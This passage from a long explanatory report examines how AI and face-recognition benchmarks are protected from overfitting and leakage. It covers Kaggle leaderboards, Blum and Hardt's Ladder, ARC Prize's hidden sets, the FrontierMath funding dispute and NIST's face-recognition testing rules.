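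5. **The error margin.** NIST's *New Report* on benchmark statistics distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The second has a wider margin, so the developer should say which one it means.
6. **The transcript check.** Who or what reviewed the transcripts, how many passes involved cheating, and the score without those passes.
7. **The sources.** Where each competitor's score came from and its date, with a note of any later correction.

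## Keeping the answers hidden and rationing feedback

A complete score report can't make up for a test that developers have tuned to, but the test's organiser can make tuning much harder, usually by hiding the test items and limiting what developers learn from their scores. Hiding the items is not enough by itself, because an entrant can work out many of the answers from the scores without seeing the questions.

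### Three sets of items

An organiser normally divides the items into three sets. Developers practise on a public set that comes with answers. During the contest, the organiser scores their submissions on a hidden set and publishes a running ranking. The organiser uses another hidden set only once, after the deadline, to decide the final ranking. Nobody can tune a system to this last set, because nobody receives a score from it before then.

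Kaggle, the contest website, mixes its two hidden sets together. Entrants receive all the test questions in random order, without the answers, and submit an answer to each. Kaggle marks every answer but shows entrants only their score on some of the questions, which sets their place on the "public leaderboard". After the deadline it reveals the scores on the rest, which form the "private leaderboard" and decide the winners.

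A team's public and private rankings can differ. In an early Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, Lubos Motl's team ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth among almost 2,000 participants on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) explains that the team had openly "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting its system's settings semi-automatically to raise the score. The team's public score was somewhat inflated, but its system was still strong.

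In a 2026 contest, entrants trained a small add-on for a language model to solve logic and number puzzles, and two submissions showed a complete reversal. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reports the results of Patel's own add-on and another entrant's, which he tested for comparison.

| Submission | Public score | Private score |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's best on the private set | 0.844 | 0.860 |
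| The other entrant's add-on | 0.856 | 0.832 |

Patel concludes that the other add-on was overfitted to the public questions, but chance could also explain the result. The contest had about 500 hidden questions, and all the scores he lists are multiples of 0.004, which suggests two sets of 250. The add-on was therefore ahead by three questions on the public set and behind by seven on the private one. On 250 questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of 2.3 points, or nearly six questions. Either way, an entrant who used the public ranking to choose between the two would have picked the one that did worse on the private set.

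Kaggle hides the answers but not the questions, so an entrant could answer the questions by hand. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this arrangement from a private test, in which developers see neither the questions nor the answers. A private test is safer, but someone other than the developer has to run the system.

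### How scores reveal the answers

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant may submit as many answer sheets as he likes. He doesn't read the questions. He does the following:

1. He fills in 200 answer sheets at random, submits them all and notes the scores.
2. He reverses every sheet that scored below half, changing each yes to no and each no to yes. A sheet that scored 48% becomes one that would score 52%.
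3. For each question, he takes the answer that most of the 200 sheets now give, and submits the result.

This last sheet will score about 64%. On new questions the entrant would score 50%, since he has learned nothing about the subject.

To see where the 64% comes from, start with one random sheet. It gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½) = 15.8. The average distance from 500, in either direction, is

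15.8 × √(2/π) = 12.6

After the reversals, every sheet has at least 500 correct answers, and the average is 512.6, or 51.26%. Each of the 200 sheets therefore has a 51.26% chance of being right about any one question, so on average 102.5 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. The majority is right when more than 100 sheets are. The average is 2.5 sheets above that threshold, or 0.36 standard deviations, so under a bell curve the majority is right about 64% of the time.

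The same steps give a formula for k sheets and n questions:

score of the final sheet ≈ Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. The table shows the results for several sizes of test.

| Hidden questions | 10 sheets | 50 sheets | 200 sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 71% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 57% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 52% | 54% |

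A large test therefore gives much more protection than a small one. The attack comes from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which used a slightly weaker version that throws away the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. Blum and Hardt tried it on a simulated contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The entrant didn't need to know which 4,000. The public score rose steadily with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

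This attack is unusually easy on yes-or-no questions. It would fail on a test that asks for whole programs, because a random program almost never works. But a developer who tries 200 reasonable versions of a system and keeps every change that raised the score is doing something similar.

### The Ladder mechanism

The attack depends on learning whether each sheet scored slightly above or below half. Blum and Hardt proposed a way to withhold this information without limiting the number of submissions. They call it the Ladder, and it works as follows:

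1. The organiser chooses a step, for example one point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser scores it on the hidden set without showing the result.
3. If the result beats the entrant's best published score by more than the step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again.

With a step of one point, five submissions might go like this.

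| Submission | Score on the hidden set | Score the entrant sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 72 |
| 4 | 68.9 | 72 |
| 5 | 72.7 | 72 |

In the attack with 200 random sheets, the best sheet would score only about 54%, so the published score could rise only a few times. The entrant would not know which of the remaining sheets to reverse.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder limits overfitting however cleverly an entrant chooses the submissions. With a suitable step, the published score is very likely to stay close to the true score of the entrant's best submission so far. After k submissions on n items, the error is at most a constant multiple of

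(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Under Kaggle's ordinary system, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. On a 1,000-item test, going from 200 to 20,000 submissions makes √(k/n) ten times as large but raises the Ladder's limit on the error by only about 11%.

The proof relies on a limit to what an entrant can learn from the replies. If the published score must rise by at least one point each time, it can rise only about 100 times on a 100-point scale. Every other reply repeats a number the entrant already has. This limits how many different sequences of replies are possible, and so how many different submissions any given strategy could produce. A large enough test can measure all of those submissions accurately.

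The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 1,000 items and 200 submissions, the full formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 34 points, even with the best choice of step. With a million items, the bound is still about 3.4 points. These are worst-case limits, and the Ladder did much better when Blum and Hardt tested it against their own attack.

The method also hides small improvements from honest entrants. In the example above, the entrant can't tell that the fifth submission is better than the third, or that the fourth is clearly worse. The step is also difficult to choose, since one that works well early in a contest may be too large near the end. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the step automatically by comparing each submission, item by item, with the previous best. If the two differ on 100 of 1,000 items, the new one must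 be ahead by more than about ten items.

They used this version to rerun a real Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The final top ten stayed the same except that sixth and eighth place swapped. The contest had already shown little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

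The Ladder can fail badly on small tests. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a contest with 120 cases, about a third of them used for the leaderboard. Each case had 1,000 measurements, all unrelated to the outcome. The simulated attacker submitted a prediction from each measurement alone and kept the last one that had improved the published score. He then tried adding each of the others to it, and continued this way for ten rounds in total, making nearly 10,000 submissions. The leaderboard error fell to about 0.4, where 1 means no skill, but the true error was still about 1.

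Under their remedy, the organiser draws several random samples from the hidden cases, allowing repeats, and publishes the average score across them, which makes very small gains hard to detect. An entrant can also weaken the Ladder by opening more accounts, since each account has its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items sufficient for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. By that rule, the organiser would have needed a test about 30 times as large to allow for the Baidu team's 30 accounts.

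### Why real contests show less overfitting

The attacks show what a hostile entrant could do. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* studied typical entrants by comparing public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests. Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions, and one had more than 35,000.

In the 34 contests that scored entrants by the share of correct answers, the average gap between the two scores was mostly within two points, and about as often negative as positive. Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores, so the researchers also looked at the top tenth separately and found that the gap in the largest contests was still at most about one point. Five contests had larger gaps, but in four of them at least one test set was very small or came from very few people, and in the fifth the organisers had not divided the items at random.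 The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

They did find more large gaps than chance alone would produce, especially among the best entries, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and warns that entrants can easily overfit to the public leaderboard. But its examples are the contests with the largest gaps, so they can't show how common the problem is.

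There are several likely reasons why practice is kinder than theory:

- **Most entrants want a better system.** Their changes have some reason behind them, and a change that helps on one set of items usually helps on another. The random answer sheets had no such reason behind them.
- **Entrants ignore small gains.** Blum and Hardt point out that someone who keeps a change only when it clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily.
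- **Systems resemble one another.** In the photograph contest, the best entries tended to fail on the same items. Two hundred similar systems give an entrant much less to choose from than 200 random sheets.
- **The final ranking uses other items.** A team that overfits to the public set gains nothing when Kaggle awards the prizes.

The researchers also question whether limits on reusing a test make results more reliable. They can't tell from their data, because Kaggle already limits how often entrants may submit and holds back a second test set until the end. A company that advertises its running score may have more reason to overfit than a Kaggle entrant, because it won't be scored on a private leaderboard later. Many tests of AI agents also have only a few hundred tasks, far fewer than the suggested 10,000.

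### ARC Prize and its 10,000 scores

ARC Prize runs the puzzle games described earlier. In its original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, a system sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The benchmark had 800 public tasks and a private set of 100, which had not changed since 2019.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that four contests had used these same 100 tasks for running scores and had given entrants about 10,000 scores. Each score could reveal a very small amount of information about the tasks. The random-sheet attack would not work here, since nobody guesses a whole grid by luck, but an entrant could still learn which of two programs solved more tasks. Chollet and colleagues called the risk of overfitting significant but did not estimate how much overfitting had raised the scores.

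For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize replaced the tasks and used separate sets for running scores and the final result. The new benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 hidden tasks for each (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Entrants made 15,154 submissions that year, which would have made the old private set unreliable even faster. With separate sets, they learned almost nothing about the tasks that decided the winner.

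Developers can still prepare for a kind of task without seeing any hidden items. The benchmark stores its colours as numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions to the models mention neither the colours nor the name of the test. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material, but they could not tell whether the training was deliberate or how much it had helped. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, such training will raise the hidden score too.

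ARC Prize responded by making its hidden tasks less like the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. The hidden games are harder and mostly work by different rules. The official leaderboard never shows scores on the public games. To show why, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves people had made.

An experiment during development supports this decision. Researchers who had seen only three public games built harnesses for them, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. These are the two extremes, but they show that a high score on familiar games can mean little for unfamiliar ones.

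The change also makes overfitting harder to detect. When the public and hidden tasks are of the same kind, a much lower score on the hidden ones is a sign of overfitting. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a system tuned on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 scored 76.1% on those and 72.9% on a hidden set. The comparison is rough, since a score on 120 tasks has a standard error of about four points. On ARC-AGI-3, a drop would not be evidence of overfitting, because the hidden games are harder by design.

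### Who writes, pays for and sees the hidden items

The security of a hidden test depends on the people who hold it. Cioppa and colleagues set a strict standard for what they call a golden sample. An independent body must hold the items, use them only for scoring, and never show them to a developer or publish them, even afterwards. Most AI benchmarks fall short of this standard, so it helps to ask who has had access to the items at each stage.

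The people who write the items know them, and their employer may have other customers. Scale AI, for example, makes hidden tests and also sells training data to AI developers. A company can keep the two activities apart, but outsiders have to trust that it does. Whoever pays for a test may also want something in return, such as early access to the items or a say in what the test covers.

#### FrontierMath

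The best-known dispute over who holds a benchmark's answers concerns FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for and then used to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had hired expert mathematicians to write the problems, and drew public criticism in January 2025 for disclosing OpenAI's funding so late. Branford and Kraft call the affair a scandal and argue that such deals undermine the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking.

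Nothing in their account shows that OpenAI broke its verbal promise not to train on the problems. Hard problems by professional mathematicians are expensive, and AI companies are among the few organisations that can afford them and want them. The more serious concern is that the promise makes sense only if OpenAI could see at least some of the problems. It could then have gained an advantage without training on them, for example by testing several versions of a model on them and continuing with the best. The promise, as Branford and Kraft describe it, would not have ruled this out.

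Disclosing the connection from the start would have let readers take it into account. A written agreement would have been easier to enforce and could also have covered use of the problems during development. The benchmark's maker can provide stronger evidence by withholding some problems from the funder. If the model does as well on these as on the others, early access probably made little difference.

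#### Testing through the company's own servers

Even a tester who keeps the questions secret has to send them to the model. The leading companies keep their models on their own servers, so every question in a hidden test reaches the company being tested. The company can promise not to store the questions or train on them, but the tester can't easily check.

The tester keeps the answers, though this may not help much. People find ARC puzzles easy. The first two people to try the original private set scored 97% and 98%, so a company that kept the questions could produce the answers cheaply. Solving a set of research-level mathematics problems would cost far more, but a company could afford that too.

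ARC Prize tests commercial models on sets it calls "semi-private" and accepts that these may leak. It never sends its fully private tasks to an outside server, so it can use them only to test software that entrants hand over. This protects the contest, but the scores of the best-known models still depend on the sets that are more likely to leak.

### Comparing the remedies

Every remedy has drawbacks, and only some protect against both leakage through scores and leakage of the test items. The table compares the main remedies.

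| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh items for each round | Writing and checking new items, and retesting older systems | The new items may be easier or harder than the old ones |
| A retirement date for each set | A steady supply of replacements | A set can leak before its date |
| Limits on attempts | Little for the organiser, but less feedback for honest entrants | Entrants can open extra accounts |
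| Running submitted software in isolation | Computers and technical support | Leading companies will not hand over their models |
| Cryptographic commitments | Very little | They do not show that an item was good or that nobody had seen it |

**Limits on attempts** are the easiest protection against leakage through scores, and most organisers set them, including NIST in its face recognition tests. They work only if the organiser knows who is submitting. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest in analysing dental scans, who found several accounts with identical scores on many of the test cases, which independent systems would almost never produce. The organisers asked the account holders for an explanation, received none, and removed the duplicates.

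An organiser can easily spot identical scores, but an entrant can disguise a copy. Patel describes a program that takes someone else's add-on, makes small random changes to all 12,010 of its components, and packages it as a new submission. He did not measure how well the altered copies score. An organiser could look for them by comparing submissions' individual answers, since two disguised copies would still make most of the same mistakes.

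**Fresh items** protect against both kinds of leakage if the organiser uses them before anyone can train on them. Cioppa and colleagues suggest keeping a set fully private at first, then using it in a contest with hidden answers, and finally releasing it as public practice material. The organiser has to keep writing new items, or the private supply runs out.

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam. The organiser keeps the tasks secret until a fixed date, by which all developers must submit a final version of their systems. An independent body runs every system in the same harness and then publishes the tasks and the scoring code. Each system gets only one score, so developers can't use repeated scores to learn about the hidden tasks. A developer who misses the date has to wait for the next exam, and results from different years are hard to compare because the tasks change.

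**Isolation** means that the organiser runs the entrant's software on a computer with no outside connection, so the software cannot send the tasks to anyone or look up answers. In the 2024 ARC Prize contest, each program had 12 hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. These limits restricted entrants to models small enough to run there, so ARC Prize kept a separate leaderboard for systems that used commercial models. It allowed those systems up to $10,000 of computing, compared with about $10 for the isolated programs. The best scores were close, at 55.5% in isolation and 53.6% on the other leaderboard, though on different hidden tasks.

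**Cryptographic commitments** let an organiser prove later that nobody changed the test. Before the contest, the organiser adds a long random number to the items and answers, runs everything through a standard formula that produces a short code, and publishes the code. Changing even one letter of the test would change the code. Nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the items, and the random number prevents anyone from checking a guess against the code. After the contest, the organiser publishes the items, answers and random number, and anyone can confirm that they give the same code.

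This would stop an organiser from dropping awkward questions after seeing the results. The same method can keep judges independent. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which reviewers of AI output commit to their votes before any of them reveals one, so that they can't copy each other. But a commitment can't prove that an item was secret, because an organiser could show the whole test to one developer and still publish a valid code.

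The best combination of methods depends on what entrants will share with the organiser. For small models that entrants are willing to share, few methods are better than isolation combined with a final test set used only once. For the leading commercial models, the safest choice is probably a set of new items that the organiser uses for one round of testing and then publishes.

### Checking a test that nobody can see

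The most serious objection to hidden tests is that outsiders can't check them for errors. Public tests often have many. FutureHouse could question the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI could find faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, only because they could read them. A hidden test may have just as many faults, and a developer who suspects that wrong answers caused a low score can't prove it. Cioppa and colleagues accept this drawback of a golden sample when a government has to choose a supplier, but not when the aim is to advance research.

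The organiser can look for faults in the test, but may take a long time to find them. When Chollet and colleagues examined all the entries to the 2020 ARC contest, they found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, all by some form of brute-force search. The best single entry had solved only 20%. Much of the test was therefore open to a method it was not meant to reward, but the same 100 tasks remained in use through 2024. The public and hidden sets also seemed to differ in difficulty, which made scores on them hard to compare.

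Organisers can reduce the risk of wrong answers without publishing the whole test. They can have several people solve each item independently and discard any item on which their answers differ. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize gave each task to between two and ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them solved it. An organiser can also publish a random sample of the hidden items so outsiders can estimate the error rate of the rest. If 100 published items contain five wrong answers, the error rate among the remaining items is probably between 2% and 11%. A reviewer with no ties to any developer could also read the whole set under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of faults.

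Outsiders can check every item only if the organiser publishes the full set, which it can do once the set is retired. Errors found then will come too late for buyers who have already relied on the scores, but the organiser can still correct the ranking and avoid the same faults in the next set.

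## How a government test works: NIST and face recognition

NIST's face recognition tests combine several of these protections. The images stay secret, developers get few attempts, and the software runs on NIST's own computers. In 2023 the agency split its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) into two programmes. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests how well software can tell who is in a picture, and FATE covers other questions, such as how old the person is. Developers from any country can take part for free. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported a total of more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers.

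### Verification and search

In one-to-one verification, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Passport gates do this when they compare a traveller's face with the photo in the passport. In one-to-many search, the software compares one photograph with a collection, called a gallery. Police use it to look for a suspect among millions of mugshots.

Both tasks use the same comparison. The software finds the face in each picture, turns it into a list of numbers called a template, and calculates how similar the two templates are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. The system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST scientist who works on the tests.

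Two error rates depend on that choice:

false match rate = comparisons of different people that reach the threshold / all comparisons of different people

false non-match rate = comparisons of the same person that fall below the threshold / all comparisons of the same person

Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. Here is an invented example with 1,000 comparisons of the same person and 1 million comparisons of different people.

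| Threshold | Same person, wrongly rejected | False non-match rate | Different people, wrongly matched | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 5 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.005% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 2% | 1 | 0.0001% |

A traveller the gate wrongly rejects loses a few minutes while an officer checks the passport, but one it wrongly accepts may enter the country on someone else's passport. A border agency would therefore probably prefer 0.70 to 0.50, even though it causes ten times as many false rejections.

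A developer could make its false non-match rate look better by lowering the threshold. Different algorithms also score on different scales. In one of Grother's examples, two recent algorithms found a strong match between photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, one with a score of 6,803.72 and the other with 0.4118. NIST deals with both problems by comparing algorithms at the same false match rate. Grother's slides use one in a million, which is also the rate Apple claims for Face ID on its phones. In the example above, the algorithm's false non-match rate at that setting would be 2%.

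#### Why searching is harder

A search involves as many comparisons as there are people in the gallery, so even a very low false match rate can produce many false matches. If the person in the photograph is not in a gallery of N people, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

If we assume that comparisons are independent and equally likely to go wrong, which is a simplification, we can estimate the chance that a search produces at least one false match. With a false match rate of one in a million, that chance is about 0.1% for a gallery of 1,000 people and 63% for a gallery of a million. With 12 million people, the size of one of NIST's mugshot galleries, we would expect about 12 false matches per search.

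NIST's search ranking is much stricter. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*, it compares how often algorithms miss a person who is in the gallery when only 0.3% of searches for people who aren't in it produce a false match. By the formula above, an algorithm searching 12 million faces would need a false match rate of about one in four billion to stay within that limit.

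Investigators often search without a threshold. The software lists the most similar faces, perhaps eight, however low their scores, and a person reviews them. If the suspect is not in the gallery, every face listed is wrong, and only the reviewer can prevent a mistake. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, algorithms often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one.

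### From the agreement to the published result

NIST explains the purpose of some of its rules, and the purpose of others is clear from the abuses described earlier, such as Baidu's extra accounts and the private tests on Arena.

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (January 2021 version, for the search test) bars anonymous participation. It requires a person with authority to commit the organisation to sign on paper and attach a business card. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) adds that developers must write from an organisational email address and have a "non-trivial web presence". These rules make it much harder to enter under 30 names, as the Baidu team did, though a company could still enter through a subsidiary or partner.

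A developer can withdraw without leaving a trace until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes all the results under the organisation's name, which prevents the selective submission that Arena allows.

The developer sends NIST a compiled, encrypted program that NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST promises to protect it as confidential business information and not to share it without permission, which probably makes companies more willing to submit programs. The program may use only the computer's main memory unless NIST allows otherwise. If it tries to contact a server, NIST will stop all the organisation's tests and delete its reports.

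Without that ban, a program could send the hidden images to its developer or get help from a larger system elsewhere. Testers of commercial language models usually can't enforce such a ban. NIST also forbids the software to adapt to the test images, because customers almost always use face recognition algorithms as delivered, without further training on their own photographs. The rule also prevents an algorithm from learning about the test during the run.

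In the validation step, the developer and NIST each run the software on the same small set of images, supplied by NIST, and should get identical templates and scores. This comparison catches installation faults that could give a good algorithm a bad result. If the outputs differ, the developer can fix the software or ask NIST to continue anyway. The validation images may not be representative of the hidden ones, so the developer learns little from this step about how to raise its score.

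NIST sends back software that is too slow, because a developer could otherwise gain accuracy by using more computing than any customer would accept. From 30 November 2026, software in NIST's similar test of iris recognition must create a template in under two seconds on a single processor core, according to the test's page, *IREX 10*. For face recognition, NIST reports speed, template size and memory use alongside accuracy.

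**The hidden images.** Only software that passes these checks goes on to the full test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes a search test that used mugshots, 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million photographs by journalists and amateurs, and 200,000 side views. NIST provides no training images, but developers know a lot about the kinds of picture to expect. Visa and passport photos roughly follow a published standard, and a sample of mugshots is publicly available. According to the 2019 FAQ, NIST also lists image types so that algorithms can adjust their processing. Developers can therefore prepare for mugshots in general but not for the particular ones in the test.

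NIST updates its reports whenever a new algorithm completes the test. Under the 2019 rules, it lists each developer's two most recent algorithms on the main website and archives the older reports. A developer therefore can't keep a lucky result on the main list while submitting new versions. But an older algorithm may also drop off the list even if it is better than its successors.

### At most three attempts a year

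According to the 2019 FAQ, NIST allowed one submission every four months to limit how fast developers could tune to the test data and how much computing NIST needed. The interval was unchanged when NIST updated *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) in April 2025. It applies to verification and search, and NIST may change it at any time. The iris test still had a four-month interval in October 2026, though NIST planned to reset it for all participants when that test reopened at the end of November.

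A face recognition developer can make about 30 submissions to one test in ten years, whereas ImageNet's limit of two a week would have allowed more than 1,000. The size of the test also makes it harder to gain much from luck. Suppose 30 equally good algorithms have a true false non-match rate of 0.2%, and NIST measures each on a million independent pairs of photos, with each pair showing the same person. The standard error is about 0.0045 percentage points, so the luckiest of the 30 would score about 0.191% on average. Real comparisons often involve the same people several times, which makes the random error larger, but the gain would still be small in absolute terms and could matter only in a very close ranking.

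The limit has less effect on what developers learn from each result. NIST reports error rates for different types of image, so a developer can see that its algorithm is weak on side views and collect more of them for training. This is ordinary product development if the algorithm also improves on customers' side views, but it is overfitting to the test if the improvement depends on peculiarities of NIST's collection.

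### What a good ranking is worth

A NIST result can decide whether a company gets to compete for a contract. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes" (a minimum condition) for many public and private contracts, and says that some explicitly require one.

Buyers may also rely on old results. In Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology, Innovatrics score high marks in NIST fingerprint biometrics test*, Neurotechnology's head of biometrics research says many tenders used results from NIST's 2012 fingerprint test until a newer test replaced it. He had an interest in calling the old ranking outdated, since his company had just achieved the highest accuracy in the new test. But if he is right, some buyers chose products using results for software that developers had long since replaced.

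Companies widely advertise good results, and having many categories makes it easier to find one. In early 2024, the Japanese company NEC came first in four of the search test's eight main categories, and the Chinese companies Cloudwalk and SenseTime each came first in two. All three could truthfully advertise a first place. NEC's announcement also mentioned that its face recognition business operated in more than 50 countries and that about 80 airports used the technology. The announcement is evidence of how NEC uses a ranking in its sales material, but not of how many customers the ranking brought.

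A company that has not come first can narrow the comparison. The US company ROC called itself the "#1 American vendor" in an announcement (ROC, 2025). Biometric Update's *Trueface among Western facial recognition accuracy leaders with high scores* reports that Trueface presented itself as the third-highest Western company in two of the search test's categories. After the August 2026 results, a French company made similar claims in the press release *IDEMIA Public Security reinforces leadership in trusted biometrics*.

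NIST requires participants who use their results to state that the results are not an endorsement. It can't stop a company from citing only its most flattering category, but it publishes all the results, so a buyer can look up the rest. Buyers often can't do this when a language model is announced, because the developer may be the only one with the missing scores.

#### When the leaders are nearly equal

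By August 2026 the leading algorithms had become hard to separate. *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that they were converging and that competition was moving to performance in use, differences between demographic groups, and difficult photographs. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps were also narrowing in one-to-many (1:N) search, where companies were competing on very large galleries and side views.

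Faults in the data matter more when the leading algorithms are close together. Grother gives two reasons why some pairs of supposedly different people score high in a gallery of 12 million mugshots. Some are twins or siblings, and others are the same person filed under two identities. In the second case the algorithm is right, but the test counts a false match. NIST then has to raise the threshold to keep the rate of false matches fixed, which may cause the algorithm to miss people it would otherwise find. A very small lead may therefore reflect how an algorithm handles mislabelled pictures.

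In October 2026 NIST also made the search test harder to enter. New participants must now reach a minimum accuracy in verification, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). Developers already had to show high accuracy in verification first for the 2019 search report. A minimum spares NIST from running millions of searches with weak software. The search ranking therefore covers only algorithms that were already good at verification, so its average is a poor guide to the face recognition market as a whole.

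### The algorithm in the ranking and the product on sale

Under the agreement, a submission "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available". It only has to be stable and follow the test plan. A developer can therefore submit an algorithm that no customer can buy, much as Meta entered an unreleased version of Llama 4 on Arena. The rule is reasonable because NIST also tests research prototypes and universities may take part, but it means buyers have to find out for themselves which algorithm a product contains.

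Old software is probably a more common problem than special test versions. Grother warns buyers about it and recommends contracts that allow regular upgrades. His Lennon example shows how much difference an upgrade can make.

| Year | Developer | False match rate at the pair's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Cogent | 48% | Failed match |
| 2014 | NEC | 0.2% | Failed match |
| 2024 | Idemia | Below 0.00005% | Strong match |
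| 2025 | Paravision | Below 0.00005% | Strong match |

The third column gives the false match rate that the owner would have to accept for the two photographs to count as a match. With the Cogent algorithm, almost half of all pairs of different people would match at that threshold. One pair of photographs isn't enough to compare the companies, but a customer still using a 2014 algorithm shouldn't expect the accuracy of a new one.

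NIST gives each algorithm a name with a number, such as "idemia_010". A buyer can ask for this number and have the contract state that the product contains that algorithm. The buyer should also ask about the settings, since changing the threshold changes the algorithm's error rates.

### Have developers tuned to NIST's images?

NIST's limit on submissions shows that the agency considers tuning a risk, but it isn't evidence that any developer has done it. As with ImageNet and GSM8K, the best check for tuning would be a new set of images of the same kind and difficulty.

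NIST's procedure makes this check possible because the agency runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on any new collection it obtains. NIST may have received those algorithms before the images, in which case the developers could not have tuned them using scores from that collection. If long-standing participants lost more accuracy than newcomers on the new images, this would suggest that repeated feedback had helped them on the old ones.

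The success of newcomers suggests that repeated feedback is not essential to doing well. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known US developer, rose quickly up the search ranking in September 2026 after a strong start in verification. This is only weak evidence, because a new company may employ people who have entered the test before.

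A similar case comes from NIST's fingerprint test. When ROC announced a first place in it, one of the company's scientists said ROC had made two submissions, while competitors had tested against the same data for more than a decade (ROC, 2026). ROC had a commercial interest in making its rivals' experience look like an unfair advantage. But if a second submission was enough to beat them, the advantage can't have been very large.

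Large improvements between submissions are harder to interpret. Biometric Update reports that Innovatrics cut its error rate in one part of the fingerprint test to 0.05%, a sixth of its previous level. The company may have built a better algorithm, used its earlier result to adjust the software to NIST's data, or done some of both. Only a test on new fingerprints could distinguish between these explanations.

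None of this is evidence of widespread deliberate tuning. There is much better evidence that the test measures accuracy on kinds of photographs that many customers don't have.

### How the images differ from those in use

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (August 2025), Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that companies and police use accuracy figures as high as 99.95% to justify face recognition in places where it will be much less accurate. They accept that NIST's test is valuable for following progress, but they give three reasons not to use it to predict accuracy on the street.

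#### Image quality

A street camera may capture a face from the side, in poor light, or partly hidden by sunglasses or a mask. Canmetin and colleagues report that 14% of the images in NIST's test now come from webcams at US service desks. These images are less controlled than mugshots, but it is still much easier to recognize faces in them than in images of a crowd in the rain.

Grother, a NIST scientist, also says that face recognition works within limits, which he calls a "capture envelope" of acceptable conditions. In one example from his slides, the head can turn left or right by up to 5 degrees, tip up or down by up to 5, and tilt sideways by up to 8. He says a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the gallery, the gallery photo isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Even then he names exceptions,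 including twins and covered faces.

Poor images can cause false matches as well as make people harder to find. Grother's slides show a 32-by-24-pixel picture getting a high similarity score against a different person's face. They also show both error rates rising as the head turns away from the camera. A threshold that gives one false match in a million on good photographs may therefore give many more on bad ones. An owner who takes that threshold from a test on clear images and uses it on street footage could also miss more people.

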